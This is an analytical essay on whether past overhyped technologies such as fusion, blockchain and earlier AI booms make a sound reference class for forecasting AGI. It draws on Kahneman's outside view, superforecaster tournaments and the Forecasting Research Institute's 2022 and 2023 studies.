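# Overhyped technologies as a reference class in forecasts of artificial general intelligence

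## Base rates, the outside view and predictions of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Forecasts of its arrival differ by decades, partly because forecasters disagree about what sort of evidence should count. People who build AI systems tend to argue from what the newest systems can do, how fast they have improved and what they still lack. Many forecasters with no background in AI have argued from the record of other technologies whose backers made similar promises, among them fusion power, nanotechnology, blockchain (the shared ledger on which Bitcoin runs) and earlier waves of AI. Those promises mostly disappointed, so these forecasters conclude that AGI will probably come later than its builders expect, or is less likely to come at all. This is the past-hype argument, and it applies a general forecasting method usually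 illustrated with the example of a school textbook that was running late.

### Inside view and outside view

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman assembled a team to write a high-school course on judgment and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, he recalls that after about a year of weekly meetings he asked everyone to write down privately how long they would need to finish a draft. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40 percent had never finished, and that he could not think of one that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. Fox had known all this when he wrote down his own estimate, which was as optimistic as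 everyone else's. The team finished the book eight years later, but by then the ministry had lost interest and nobody ever used it.

Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky later named the two ways of answering. The team's guess came from the inside view, which means forecasting from the details of the case itself, such as the chapters planned and the time spent on the first two. Fox's answer came from the outside view, which means forecasting from the record of similar cases, called the reference class. Here the reference class was other teams that had developed a curriculum from scratch. A base rate is the share of the class in which some outcome occurred. In this class, 40 percent of the teams never finished.

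Wishful thinking was only one reason the inside view failed. The first chapters were easier than the later ones, so the early pace was a bad guide. Divorces, illnesses and trouble with the bureaucracy then slowed the work, and no one could have put these in a plan. Each such event is unlikely, but so many are possible that a long project will run into some. A forecaster who uses the outside view doesn't need to list them, because the delays of earlier teams already include their effects. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, write that decision makers in general forecast too optimistically because they treat their problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past.

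Kahneman calls the close match between Fox's figures and the outcome a fluke. He claims only that the outside view, with a properly chosen reference class, shows roughly where the answer lies. The forecaster then adjusts for what is special about the case. Econlib's *Outside First* (2015) quotes an example from *Superforecasting*, the popular book by Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner. A forecaster guessing whether a certain family owns a pet starts with the share of American households that own one, about 62 percent, and only then considers what is known about the family.

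In *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?*, an essay for the prediction platform Metaculus, Beck points out that forecasters use the term "base rate" for two different things. One is the share of a population that has some trait. If 5 percent of a population has red hair, a person picked at random has a 5 percent chance of having it. The other is how often something has happened in the past. If North Korea had tested a long-range missile in 5 percent of the past fifty years, 5 percent would be a sensible starting estimate for next year, but missile tests don't happen at random, and politics could make the true chance far higher or lower. A base rate for AGI is harder to set because AGI has never been achieved, so forecasters have to choose other things to base it on.

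Beck also gives a case in which the base rate misled people. In the first phase of the COVID-19 pandemic, a forecaster looking at American history would have found annual inflation above 5 percent in 15 of the previous 73 years and in none of the previous 30. Either figure would have led to a low estimate, but prices then surged. Beck admits that he stayed too close to the base rate himself. He advises departing from a base rate when the underlying conditions have changed dramatically, and keeping it when in doubt. Much of the dispute over AI forecasts is about whether conditions have changed that much for AI.

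### Superforecasters and what their record covers

The strongest believers in the outside view are superforecasters, generalists who have proved accurate on short-range questions in forecasting tournaments. The name comes from a competition that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five teams put probabilities on hundreds of questions about world affairs. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers online and won. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, credit the win to several things, including training against common biases, better ways of combining people's forecasts, and putting the best individuals together in elite teams.

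The Good Judgment Project's superforecasters were the top 2 percent of each year's volunteers. According to *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019), a review for the research group AI Impacts, about 70 percent of them kept that status the following year. Luck can't explain that, although working in elite teams probably helped them.

Superforecasters have continued to do well since then. Good Judgment Inc, which grew out of the project and sells their forecasts, compared them with the public on 108 questions posed between 2015 and 2021. The company's white paper, *Superforecasters* (Karvetski 2021), matched forecasts made on the same question on the same day and found that the superforecasters' error scores were 35.9 percent lower. Their stated probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by an average of 1.4 percentage points, against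 6.8 for the public. The company was evaluating its own product, and the comparison group was open to anyone who signed up. But the gap is large, and it held at every time horizon Karvetski examined, up to 300 days before the outcome.

One reason such forecasters put so much weight on base rates is that they learned to do so in a setting where their forecasts were scored. *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) contrasts two answers to a 2019 question on whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile that summer. One forecaster reasoned from Kim Jong Un's character, saying that he acts up when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last known launch of that kind had been in 2017. Over hundreds of scored questions, answers like the second, which consider how often an event happens, tend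 to score better.

To test this, Karvetski's team trained a text classifier to recognise explanations that use a comparison class (another name for a reference class) and ran it on 27,507 explanations by 485 forecasters. Use of comparison classes had a correlation of 0.18 with accuracy, against 0.12 for the length of the explanation. In data from the Good Judgment Project the correlation was 0.32, higher than for any other feature of the text. The effect is real but modest. A correlation of 0.32 would account for about a tenth of the variation in accuracy, and some of that must reflect other things that better forecasters also do well.

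In an experiment, the Good Judgment Project gave a randomly chosen group of its volunteers an hour of training that included using reference classes. Kokotajlo reports that the trained group made better forecasts in all four years. When trained forecasters tagged their explanations with the principles they had used, the use of comparison (reference) classes was the only principle associated with significantly better scores.

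None of these tests had much to do with the arrival of a new technology. Karvetski and colleagues sort the 399 questions of a later IARPA tournament, held in 2019, by subject:

| Subject | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Politics and international relations | 279 | 70% |
| Economics and finance | 55 | 14% |
| Health and disease | 31 | 8% |
| Natural sciences and climate | 19 | 5% |
| Technology | 15 | 4% |

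The average question stayed open for 97 days. Even under the "technology" heading, the two examples are whether a serious nuclear accident would occur within three months and whether Telecom Italia would announce a merger or joint venture with another Italian firm. Neither is about whether an unproven technology will work.

Kokotajlo writes that political events seem somewhat predictable up to two years ahead and much less so at five, ten or twenty, so the tournaments give no direct evidence on how well reference classes work for advanced AI. He still thinks the habits are worth copying, because they look like general skills for finding things out, and people who were good at one sort of geopolitical question tended to be good at others. That seems fair to me, but accuracy on many subjects six months ahead doesn't prove that someone can forecast any subject thirty years ahead.

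In the podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, acknowledges that superforecasters' record of accuracy is a reason to listen to them. But they earned that record in ordinary times and over short horizons. If AI is changing so fast that only people at the frontier can follow it, there is a case for deferring to domain experts, who are chosen for their knowledge of the subject. He also warns that both groups could be wrong in the same direction.

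### What would count as AGI

The phrase "matches people across most cognitive work" can be read in several ways. "People" could mean average adults or leading professionals, and "most" could mean half of all tasks or nearly all of them. A system might only have to do the work in a laboratory test, or it might have to do it cheaply enough that firms use it. Stricter readings imply later dates for AGI.

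Karger says in the same interview that published estimates range from the next few years to centuries, depending on who is answering and how they define AGI. In his institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a median date of 2060 for an AI system that met a long list of capabilities and 2050 for one that had written three New York Times bestsellers. Domain experts gave 2046 and 2038. Changing the milestone therefore moved the date about as much as changing the group of forecasters. A sceptic can say how many years too early a company head's date is only if both are predicting the same milestone.

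### Three meanings of "overhyped"

The word "overhyped" can mean that a technology came late, that it came but changed less than its promoters promised, or that it never came. Kahneman's account of his textbook project illustrates all three. The book took eight years against a forecast of two, it had no effect on any school once finished, and four in ten of the teams that Fox remembered produced nothing.

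How a forecaster should adjust for the claim that AI is overhyped depends on what "overhyped" means. If similar technologies arrived late, the forecaster should move the date for AGI back but may still regard it as nearly certain. If similar technologies never arrived, there is reason to lower the probability of AGI by every date, including distant ones. If they arrived on time but had smaller effects than expected, there is no reason to doubt the date unless the definition of AGI includes economic effects.

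Investors can lose money on a technology that succeeds. British investors put large sums into railway shares in the 1840s, and many lost heavily when prices fell, but the country still got its railways. Many buyers of internet shares in the late 1990s also lost heavily in the crash of 2000, but the internet went on to do much of what its promoters had promised. A collapse in AI share prices would be good evidence that buyers had overpaid but weak evidence about AGI, except that a crash can delay AGI by cutting research funding.

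### The argument in four steps

With the terms in place, the past-hype argument can take a form definite enough to examine.

1. People who build or fund AI promise that AGI will come soon. What is such a promise worth as evidence? Insiders know the work best, but they also gain from optimism, and a promise they would make in any case carries little information.
2. Insiders in a similar position made similar promises about earlier technologies and were wrong. How often were they wrong, and in which sense of "overhyped"? Famous failures are easy to remember, but a rate also requires a count of the promises that came good.
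3. AI resembles those earlier cases. In what respect? A likeness in the tone of the promises is easy to find. It matters much less than a likeness in whatever held the other technologies up, such as cost, unsolved physics or a lack of buyers.
4. A forecaster should therefore discount the promise about AGI. By how much, and should the discount fall on the date, the probability or the expected effects?

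Fox's figures illustrate how much the choice of reference class can change a forecast. His class of curriculum committees turned a two-year estimate into seven to ten years, a factor of three and a half to five, and added a 40 percent chance of failure. The same correction would move a promise of AGI within five years to between 17 and 25 years away, with a 40 percent chance that the project never succeeds. Curriculum committees are not a serious reference class for AGI, but a forecaster who uses fusion power or blockchain instead is making the same calculation, and the size of the correction still depends entirely on which cases are in the class.

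## The appeal to past hype in forecasters' own words

The Forecasting Research Institute has run two projects in which superforecasters had to explain in writing what they expected of AI. In the 2022 tournament, teams summarised their arguments question by question. In a smaller debate the following year, sceptics about AI risk spent eight weeks arguing with people who were worried about it. Forecasters in the tournament cited past hype mostly to argue against early dates for AGI, while participants in the debate cited it mostly to argue against the idea that powerful AI would quickly transform the world.

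### How the tournament worked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and asked about threats to humanity such as nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the forecasts of AI's arrival with the institute, counts 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters and 89 experts. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues write in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the experts included well-published AI researchers, but also graduate students with a background in synthetic biology and think-tank researchers who study existential risk in general.

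The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to pay the winners. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, they instead rewarded correct forecasts of nearer events (such as a small pandemic), correct guesses about what other participants would forecast, and arguments that persuaded other people. They asked everyone to concentrate on at least 15 of the 59 questions.

Two of the questions were about the arrival of AGI. Question 44 asked when a single system would be able to pass a two-hour Turing test against a judge trying to expose it, answer questions well across many fields, solve programming problems like those in job interviews, and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge within 100 hours of play. Question 51 asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by certain dates that AGI existed. Only about thirty superforecasters answered each question. Participants also argued about when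 AGI would arrive under Questions 3 and 4, which were about catastrophes caused by AI.

For each question, a team wrote a rationale that collected its members' main arguments on every side. Hadshar quotes nine teams, numbered 336 to 344. These passages are good evidence of which arguments forecasters discussed, but not of how much each one mattered, because a rationale doesn't show whose forecast an argument changed, or by how much.

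Few forecasts changed. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that after four months of discussion, neither the specialists nor the superforecasters had materially changed the other group's views. They find this less puzzling if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already thought. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later found the two groups equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

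### Past hype in the team rationales

Team 337 appealed most directly to AI's record of missing predicted dates. In its rationale for question 4, the members who thought catastrophe unlikely doubted that AI would advance as fast as the others feared, or reach AGI at all, because it had "missed forecast attainment points before". On question 44, the team wrote that "AI predictions seem to have fallen on the optimistic side", while granting that predictions about technology are sometimes too pessimistic. Unusually, the team also cited sources: a Wikipedia list of past AI predictions, another Wikipedia page with the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, and an analysis of how AI questions on Metaculus had resolved.

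Kurzweil was the only person whom more than one team cited for failed predictions. Team 336 wrote in two rationales that there had been "bold claims on impending AGI (Kurzweil for example) that didn't pan out". But in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he expected machines to reach human level in 2029, which was still seven years away in 2022, so that prediction had not yet failed. Team 337 cited his claims about 2019. A forecaster can fairly hold those against him, since someone who was wrong about 2019 deserves less trust about 2029, but they weren't predictions of AGI. Team 341, by contrast, listed him with Ajeya Cotra, who had written a long report on when to expect transformative AI, among the people who had thought hard about the subject and to whom it might be wise to defer.

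Some teams claimed more broadly that experts in general are too optimistic. On question 4, team 340 wrote that AI experts and enthusiasts had "erred on the side of extreme optimism", and it recommended taking all expert forecasts with a grain of salt. On question 44, team 341 noted that experts typically expect their own field to develop rapidly. Team 342 singled out Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, and advised against putting much weight on him because of his extreme confidence and his "track record of incorrect predictions". The claim that experts are too optimistic applies just as much to the technologies that succeeded, so it gives no particular reason to group AI with the ones that failed.

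Only one of these passages, from team 337 on question 51, includes numbers. The team argued that predictions of the future are more often than not "wildly optimistic", and used this to support forecasts for AGI of close to 0 percent by 2030, 15 to 40 percent by 2050 and about 70 percent by 2100. Members who reasoned this way were skeptical about how soon AGI would arrive, but still thought it more likely than not within the century.

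Team 341's rationale for question 44 best explains what divided people. A few members had median dates within a decade, because they projected recent trends forward and the models of the past year or two had impressed them. Others took what the team called the "long view", noting that people had been talking about AI for about 75 years and that many optimistic predictions in that time had "failed to account for potential challenges". Both groups extrapolated from AI's past, but they reached different forecasts because the first used the last couple of years and the second used all 75.

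None of these arguments explains why the old pattern should repeat. Team 343 came closer to an explanation when it wrote that earlier approaches to machine learning had also expanded capabilities dramatically, only to "run up against the limits of what that paradigm was capable of accomplishing". Progress of this kind follows an S-shaped curve, which looks exponential until it bends, and a forecaster on the steep part can't tell where the bend will come. This is a better argument than a list of failed predictions because it identifies something that held earlier AI back and could hold deep learning back too. But not knowing where the bend will come is no reason to think it is near.

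None of the passages Hadshar quotes includes a base rate for the reference class the forecasters had in mind. The teams wrote "many" and "more often than not", but none said how many predictions about AI had come due or what share had failed.

Past hype was also only one of many arguments for late dates, and a superforecaster could have defended a late date without it. Most of the other arguments came from the inside view. Several teams thought that AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough beyond deep learning. Team 341 pointed out that most human behaviour has never been digitised, so for most problems there would be no training data. On a question about spending, it expected the cost of the largest training runs to outgrow the budgets of even the biggest companies within a few years. Other teams mentioned war, regulation and the difficulty of getting one system to do four unrelated things.

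### Milestones reached early

The opposing rationales also appealed to a track record. On question 44, team 343 cited machine learning's recent history of "reaching milestones faster than expected". The team argued that researchers had repeatedly named tasks that seemed impossible and then achieved them within a decade or two, so they might build the system in question by the late 2020s or early 2030s. On question 3, it added that AI in particular domains was often ahead of experts' predictions, but acknowledged the objection that "domain-specific AI is not the same as AGI".

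Team 341 collected signs that other forecasters were being surprised. One was Gato, a DeepMind system that handled many kinds of task with a single model. The Metaculus median for a weak form of AGI had moved six years closer during 2022, and the median for a stronger form had dropped by 15 years within months. Team 341 also compared two surveys of AI researchers. The combined forecast in 2016 gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence within 45 years, and the 2022 forecast gave the same chance within 37 years. The expected wait had shrunk by eight years over a six-year period, whereas it would have stayed the same for a technology that is always thirty years away. A sceptic would answer that this is still expert opinion, which forecasters should discount under the past-hype argument.

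The two sides were mostly talking about different predictions. Sceptics meant grand claims about AGI and AI's future in general, while their opponents meant narrower forecasts of when a system would manage a particular task. AI could well have fallen short of the grand claims and still managed particular tasks earlier than forecast. All this evidence was available before forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

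### Peter McCluskey's account

Peter McCluskey took part as a superforecaster and was more worried about AI than most of them. In *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a July 2023 LessWrong post that Astral Codex Ten quotes at length, he recalls that many superforecasters suspected recent progress was "the same kind of hype that led to prior disappointments with AI". He couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with a man who thought it a great mystery how an AI could understand causality. McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematics of cause and effect, and he came to think the problem might be solvable. The man probably had similar objections that they never discussed.

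McCluskey finds the suspicion understandable, since anyone who followed AI through headlines or reports for the general reader would have seen 75 years of overstatement, with success always about thirty years away. He concedes that an industry rarely switches from overstating its progress to understating it, but he believes AI had done so by 2022. His impression was that the most general AI system of the day had gone from superseding under 1 percent of human cognition a decade earlier to roughly 10 percent. He admits that he hasn't managed to turn this into solid evidence, so a superforecaster who had learned to distrust impressions had no strong reason to accept his.

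The sceptics also reminded McCluskey of technologies, such as the internet, that had less effect than people predicted, for instance on economic growth. He allows that such cases create a presumption against whoever predicts the biggest effects. But the internet did arrive, so it is a precedent for AGI having smaller effects, not for it arriving later.

McCluskey is only one witness, and he saw a small part of the tournament and wrote after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made his side look better. Still, the team rationales contain the same appeal to AI's past disappointments, so there is little reason to doubt that he heard it often. His explanation, that the sceptics hadn't looked closely, is more open to question. Another participant made the opposite complaint in a comment on Astral Codex Ten, saying that most of the people worried about AI had only a surface-level understanding of machine learning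 and hadn't engaged with its serious critics. Both agree that the format gave participants little chance to discuss the subject in depth.

The organisers' own reading also counts against hype as the main explanation for the superforecasters' lower estimates of AI risk. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten reproduces, they write that these estimates didn't primarily come from expecting another "AI winter", a period in which progress slows down. Superforecasters and experts gave similar answers to three questions about AI benchmark scores in 2030, whereas someone who thought recent progress was mere hype should have predicted lower scores. Many superforecasters probably expected the scores to keep rising but doubted that high scores would amount to general intelligence.

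### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and more time. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two domain experts. All had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 percent in the tournament, and had stood out for good rationales and for being easy to work with. They also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, who were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. The organisers expected this group to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI (extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation) above 10 percent. To find its members, they started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

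In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. The sceptics first read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this could be humanity's most important century, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp, and each had to summarise the other's view. Participants and organisers suggested about 250 questions that might explain the disagreement. The participants then made quick forecasts on 33 questions and spent longer on four. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

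By the end, the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 had risen from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The concerned group's had fallen from 25 to 20 percent, but three of the six people who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to that spring's policy response to AI. The medians on other questions show more clearly where the two groups disagreed. "Powerful AI" here means AI that outperforms humans cognitively in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains, as judged by a panel of economists.

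| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Powerful AI by 2100, but without wide deployment | 20.4% | 4% |
| World economy grows more than 15% in some year before 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

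The sceptics were thus slightly more confident than their opponents that powerful AI would exist by 2100. These 11 people were chosen for their views on extinction, so they can't be taken to represent superforecasters in general, and the recent release of GPT-4 may have raised their forecasts. But the superforecasters in the tournament had already leaned the same way, with a median of about 75 percent on Bostrom affirming AGI by 2100. Past hype hadn't persuaded the sceptics that the technology would never come. They disagreed with the concerned group about what would follow. They gave a 20 percent chance that powerful AI would exist but hardly anyone would use it. They also expected humans to stay in charge for four centuries longer than the concerned group did, and three of the 11 said humans would never lose that position.

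### Driverless cars and slow adoption

The sceptics gave the driverless car as one precedent for expecting AI that beats people at almost everything to take a long time to change the world. A car that copes with ordinary traffic still needs a human for the rare situations it can't handle, and engineers have spent far longer on this "long tail" of hard cases than on ordinary driving. Similarly, the sceptics expected that even if AI did more than 95 percent of cognitive tasks, many important ones would still require people.

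This is more useful than pointing to a failed promise because it explains what caused the delay, so a forecaster can ask whether the same cause applies elsewhere. Rare errors matter so much in driving because they can kill someone before anyone can intervene. In work where a person can check the result before it is used, such as drafting or most programming, AI can be useful long before it has mastered the hard cases. Driverless cars are also a precedent for delay rather than failure, since by the spring of 2023 driverless taxis were already carrying passengers in parts of Phoenix and San Francisco.

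Other sceptics argued that people take up new technologies slowly. Rosenberg and colleagues give the participants aliases. Blake recalled that people had often wrongly predicted the death of an old technology because they underestimated how attached its users were. Ash proposed that any substantially new technology that will be widely available in 2030 should already have a consumer market. By this test, virtual reality might be widely available by 2030, unless it fell into "a pit of despair and neglect", but humanoid robots that could do human tasks would not. The test is a good one, but it can also support less sceptical forecasts, since ChatGPT had already been on sale for months in 2023, when there was hardly any market for such robots.

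Some sceptics also thought that development itself would take longer than planned, for the same sort of reason that delayed Kahneman's textbook. Blake compared warnings of an AI catastrophe to the Y2K scare, when people feared that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because their programs stored years as two digits. The Y2K scare is a precedent for an overhyped danger rather than an overhyped technology, and it is hard to learn from because programmers had spent years fixing the fault before the date arrived.

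Rosenberg and colleagues write that the concerned participants also accepted that people had often predicted huge social changes from technologies that turned out to matter little, but thought such precedents a poor guide to something as new as AGI. One of these participants, Wesley, argued that different reference classes lead to different starting probabilities, and that this alone should make forecasters wary of starting with an extreme one. The group's own favourite precedent was the extinction of many large mammals after humans, a more intelligent species, reached new continents.

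These sceptics also knew how fast AI was moving. When the organisers asked for the best arguments on the other side, the sceptics Hank, Eve and James each wrote that AI had progressed faster than people expected. The sceptics' median forecast was 70 percent on a question about AI coding by 2030, compared with 65 percent for the concerned group. On a question about solving novel mathematical problems, the sceptics' median was 20 percent and the concerned group's was 10. The sceptics had stronger doubts about physical tasks, and gave a 5 percent chance that a robot could assemble a detailed model car by 2030, compared with the other group's 20 percent. McCluskey's description of people who mistook progress for hype doesn't fit these forecasters, although by then they had read far more about AI than most superforecasters had in 2022.

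Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary argued about who had the burden of proof. One commenter pointed out that nobody has ever built AGI, or a technology that could kill everyone, so a sceptic can point to the record while the other side has to construct a theory. That may explain why the concerned group relied so much on long chains of reasoning. Another replied that, whatever the explanation, long and complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong. The lack of precedent is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, though, because technologies that were eventually built also had no precedent beforehand, just like those that never were.

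### Fusion, nanotechnology and blockchain

The superforecasters compared AGI with the internet, driverless cars, virtual reality and, most often, AI itself. None of the rationales that Hadshar quotes mentions fusion power, nanotechnology or blockchain. Rosenberg and colleagues don't include them either in their examples of the historical reference classes that came up in 2023: the Industrial Revolution, the extinctions that followed the arrival of humans, earlier fears about technology such as Y2K, and the economic growth that new technologies brought in other periods. Some forecasters may well have had fusion, nanotechnology or blockchain in mind, and Team 337's remark that past predictions about present technology had generally been too optimistic could cover all three. But this evidence doesn't show that the superforecasters put AGI in the same class as these technologies.

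The forecasters did not discount every promising technology, either. Teams 336 and 341 both cited quantum computing as a reason to expect more from AI, and team 341 wrote that it had the potential to "supercharge AI applications". In 2022 quantum computers had not yet done any commercially useful AI work, and their backers had been making large promises for years. A forecaster who distrusted technological promises in general would have been equally wary of quantum computing. The distrust in the rationales was mostly of predictions about AI, a much smaller class than overhyped technologies in general, with far fewer finished cases to count.

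## Choosing the class and turning it into a probability

The forecasters of 2022 and 2023 distrusted promises about AI, but they didn't count how many earlier promises had failed. To turn that distrust into a probability, a forecaster has to decide which past cases to count, find out what became of them, and work out what those outcomes imply for a technology that nobody has built. Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of cases.

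### Reference class forecasting

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, describes how planners came to use the outside view in practice. He and two colleagues had found that forecasts of demand for public works were inaccurate. He blames optimism and deliberate misrepresentation by people who want their project approved. Reference class forecasting avoids both by basing the forecast on the outcomes of finished projects. The American Planning Association endorsed the method in 2005.

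APM's *How can project managers reduce risk in an uncertain world* describes the method in three steps. The planner picks a relevant class of past projects, works out the probability distribution of their outcomes, and uses it to find the most likely outcome for the new project. In Lovallo and Kahneman's 2003 version, quoted in Collins's *The outside view*, the planner instead finishes by placing the new project at an appropriate point along the distribution.

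Suppose a city wants a tram line and finds that half of forty finished lines cost at least 30 percent more than planned. If the city accepts an even chance of staying within budget, it should add 30 percent to its engineers' estimate. The calculation is easy because the forty lines are similar, each has a budget and a final cost, and the records include the lines that went badly, but AGI forecasters have no set of past cases as uniform or as well recorded.

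### One case, many classes

Any single case belongs to many classes, and their base rates differ. An insurer who knew only that a customer was fifty would estimate some chance of death within the year. Learning that the customer smokes would raise the estimate, and learning that the customer runs marathons would lower it. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who gave the reference class problem its classic statement, advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. But each extra detail shrinks the class, which becomes too small for reliable statistics long before the forecaster has used every relevant fact. For AGI, the narrowest class consists of attempts to build AGI, and none of them has succeeded or finally failed.

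Hájek's *The reference class problem is your problem too* argues that all the main interpretations of probability have a version of this problem, including the one on which probabilities are degrees of belief, though philosophers often treat it as a difficulty only for people who define probability as a frequency. So a forecaster who calls 10 percent a personal opinion still faces the problem, because that opinion depends on whether the forecaster thinks of AI as a much-promoted technology, a branch of computer science or a new kind of mind.

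Kahneman and Lovallo wanted the cases to be "similar in relevant respects" to the one at hand. At least five classes have some claim to that for AI:

| Class | What the forecaster counts | Usual effect on an AGI forecast | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyped technologies | Promises about technologies that caused similar excitement | Later or less likely | People remember failures as hype and successes as progress |
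| Earlier AI booms | Dates promised for AI in past decades | Later | Very few cases, built on different methods |
| General-purpose technologies, such as electricity | Years from invention to large economic effects | Slower effects | Every member of the class arrived |
| All expert forecasts about technology | Share that came true on time | Depends on the count | Small improvements sit beside great leaps |
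| Benchmark trends | How fast scores on earlier tests rose | Sooner | A high score may not amount to general intelligence |

Part of the disagreement comes from using these classes to answer different questions. Benchmarks are the closest to tram lines, since there are many of them and they all produce a number, but forecasters can use them only to predict when AI will reach a certain score, and must still argue that the score means AGI. General-purpose technologies are a good guide to how long factories and offices take to reorganise around an invention, but not to whether an invention will arrive, because nobody calls something a general-purpose technology until it has.

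In an essay on his own expectations, the superforecaster Malcolm Murray classes AI as a technological advance. He gives a 60 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2030, decades earlier than the superforecasters' medians in 2022, but a 90 percent chance that US growth will not set a record. These forecasts are consistent. The American economy absorbed electricity and computers without a lasting jump in its growth rate, so a forecaster who treats AI as one more technological advance has good reason to doubt that it will bring record growth. The class is much less help with the date because it includes only technologies that did advance, so the 60 percent needs support from elsewhere.

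### Selecting by outcome

People call a technology "overhyped" after it has disappointed them, so a class of overhyped technologies has a low delivery rate by construction. That low rate can't be evidence that AI will disappoint too, which is the central flaw in the simplest version of the past-hype argument.

Suppose 100 technologies all attracted bold promises, and 40 delivered while 60 disappointed. The useful success rate is 40 percent. A forecaster who looks up "overhyped technologies" finds only the 60 disappointments and gets a rate of zero, while one who looks up "inventions that changed the world" finds only the 40 successes and gets 100 percent. Neither can find the useful rate, because each list leaves out the technologies with the opposite outcome.

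Optimists make the same mistake in reverse when they draw their reference class only from successes. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, lists 11 ambitious goals that scientists and engineers eventually reached, after a median of 75 years. He acknowledges that a list of successes is a biased sample and lowers one of his estimates to allow for it.

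A sceptic could reply that "overhyped" is shorthand for things anyone could see at the time, such as excited newspaper coverage, money raised on promises and no working product. If most technologies with those features failed, AI deserves the same discount. This is the strongest form of the argument, and it may be right, but it depends on a count that includes the technologies with the same features that succeeded. Such a count needs a definition that somebody could have applied without knowing how things turned out. For example, a technology could belong to the class on a given date if:

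- its developers had publicly promised, within thirty years, a particular capability that no existing machine had;
- they or their funders claimed that it would change several industries or everyday life;
- more than one organisation was paying a full-time team to develop it;
- most specialists believed it was physically possible.

The researcher would first choose a date and sources, perhaps the science magazines and government technology surveys of a single year, then list every technology that qualified, and only then look up what happened. For each one, the researcher would check separately whether the capability came by the promised date, whether it came within twice the promised time, and whether it had the promised effects.

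Under this definition, fusion power would qualify in 1960. Communications satellites would qualify in 1958, and in 1962 one relayed live television across the Atlantic. Blockchain probably would not qualify in 2015, because Bitcoin had already been running for six years and the promises were mainly about what banks and governments would do with a technology that worked. This suggests that blockchain is a poor precedent for whether AGI can be built, though it may be a fair one for how widely people would use it.

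AI would qualify in several decades. Those entries aren't independent, because they share a goal and some of the same obstacles, so five entries for AI should count for less than five different technologies. The thresholds are also a matter of judgment, and the delivery rate would change if someone reasonably preferred twenty years to thirty or required a minimum budget. But anyone can check how much it changes, which isn't possible when a forecaster has simply named three disappointments.

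### Reference class tennis

A careful definition doesn't settle which class to use. One person compares AI to fusion, and another compares it to the arrival of humans among the large mammals. The first replies with the Y2K scare, and the second with the Industrial Revolution. People who argue about AI forecasts call this reference class tennis. It rarely ends in agreement, because choosing a class requires agreeing on what AI is like, which is what they disagreed about to begin with.

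Defenders of the outside view make a good case that reference classes can be useful even when a question belongs to many of them. Every question in a forecasting tournament does, and the forecasters who used reference classes still scored better than those who didn't. Some defenders go further and say that people are so bad at reasoning from the details of a case that even a rough class is an improvement.

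Tournament forecasters get to practise. After answering hundreds of questions about elections and missile tests, they soon learn which kinds of reference class work. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, distinguish finding one individual probability from making many such predictions at once, and argue that the problem is easier at scale. They write about statistics and machine learning, but the distinction also applies here. AGI is a single case with no feedback until the end, so tournament results give only limited reassurance about any choice of class for it.

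Two years after favourably reviewing the Good Judgment Project's methods, Daniel Kokotajlo asked people to stop using the term "outside view" in *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), because he thought the vocabulary was making these arguments worse. The term originally meant reference class forecasting, but in conversation he had heard people apply it to extrapolating a trend, deferring to a survey of experts, averaging several methods, adjusting for a suspected bias, and dismissing an idea because it sounded like science fiction. He listed Ajeya Cotra's well-known model of AI timelines among both the things people called the outside view and the things they called the inside view.

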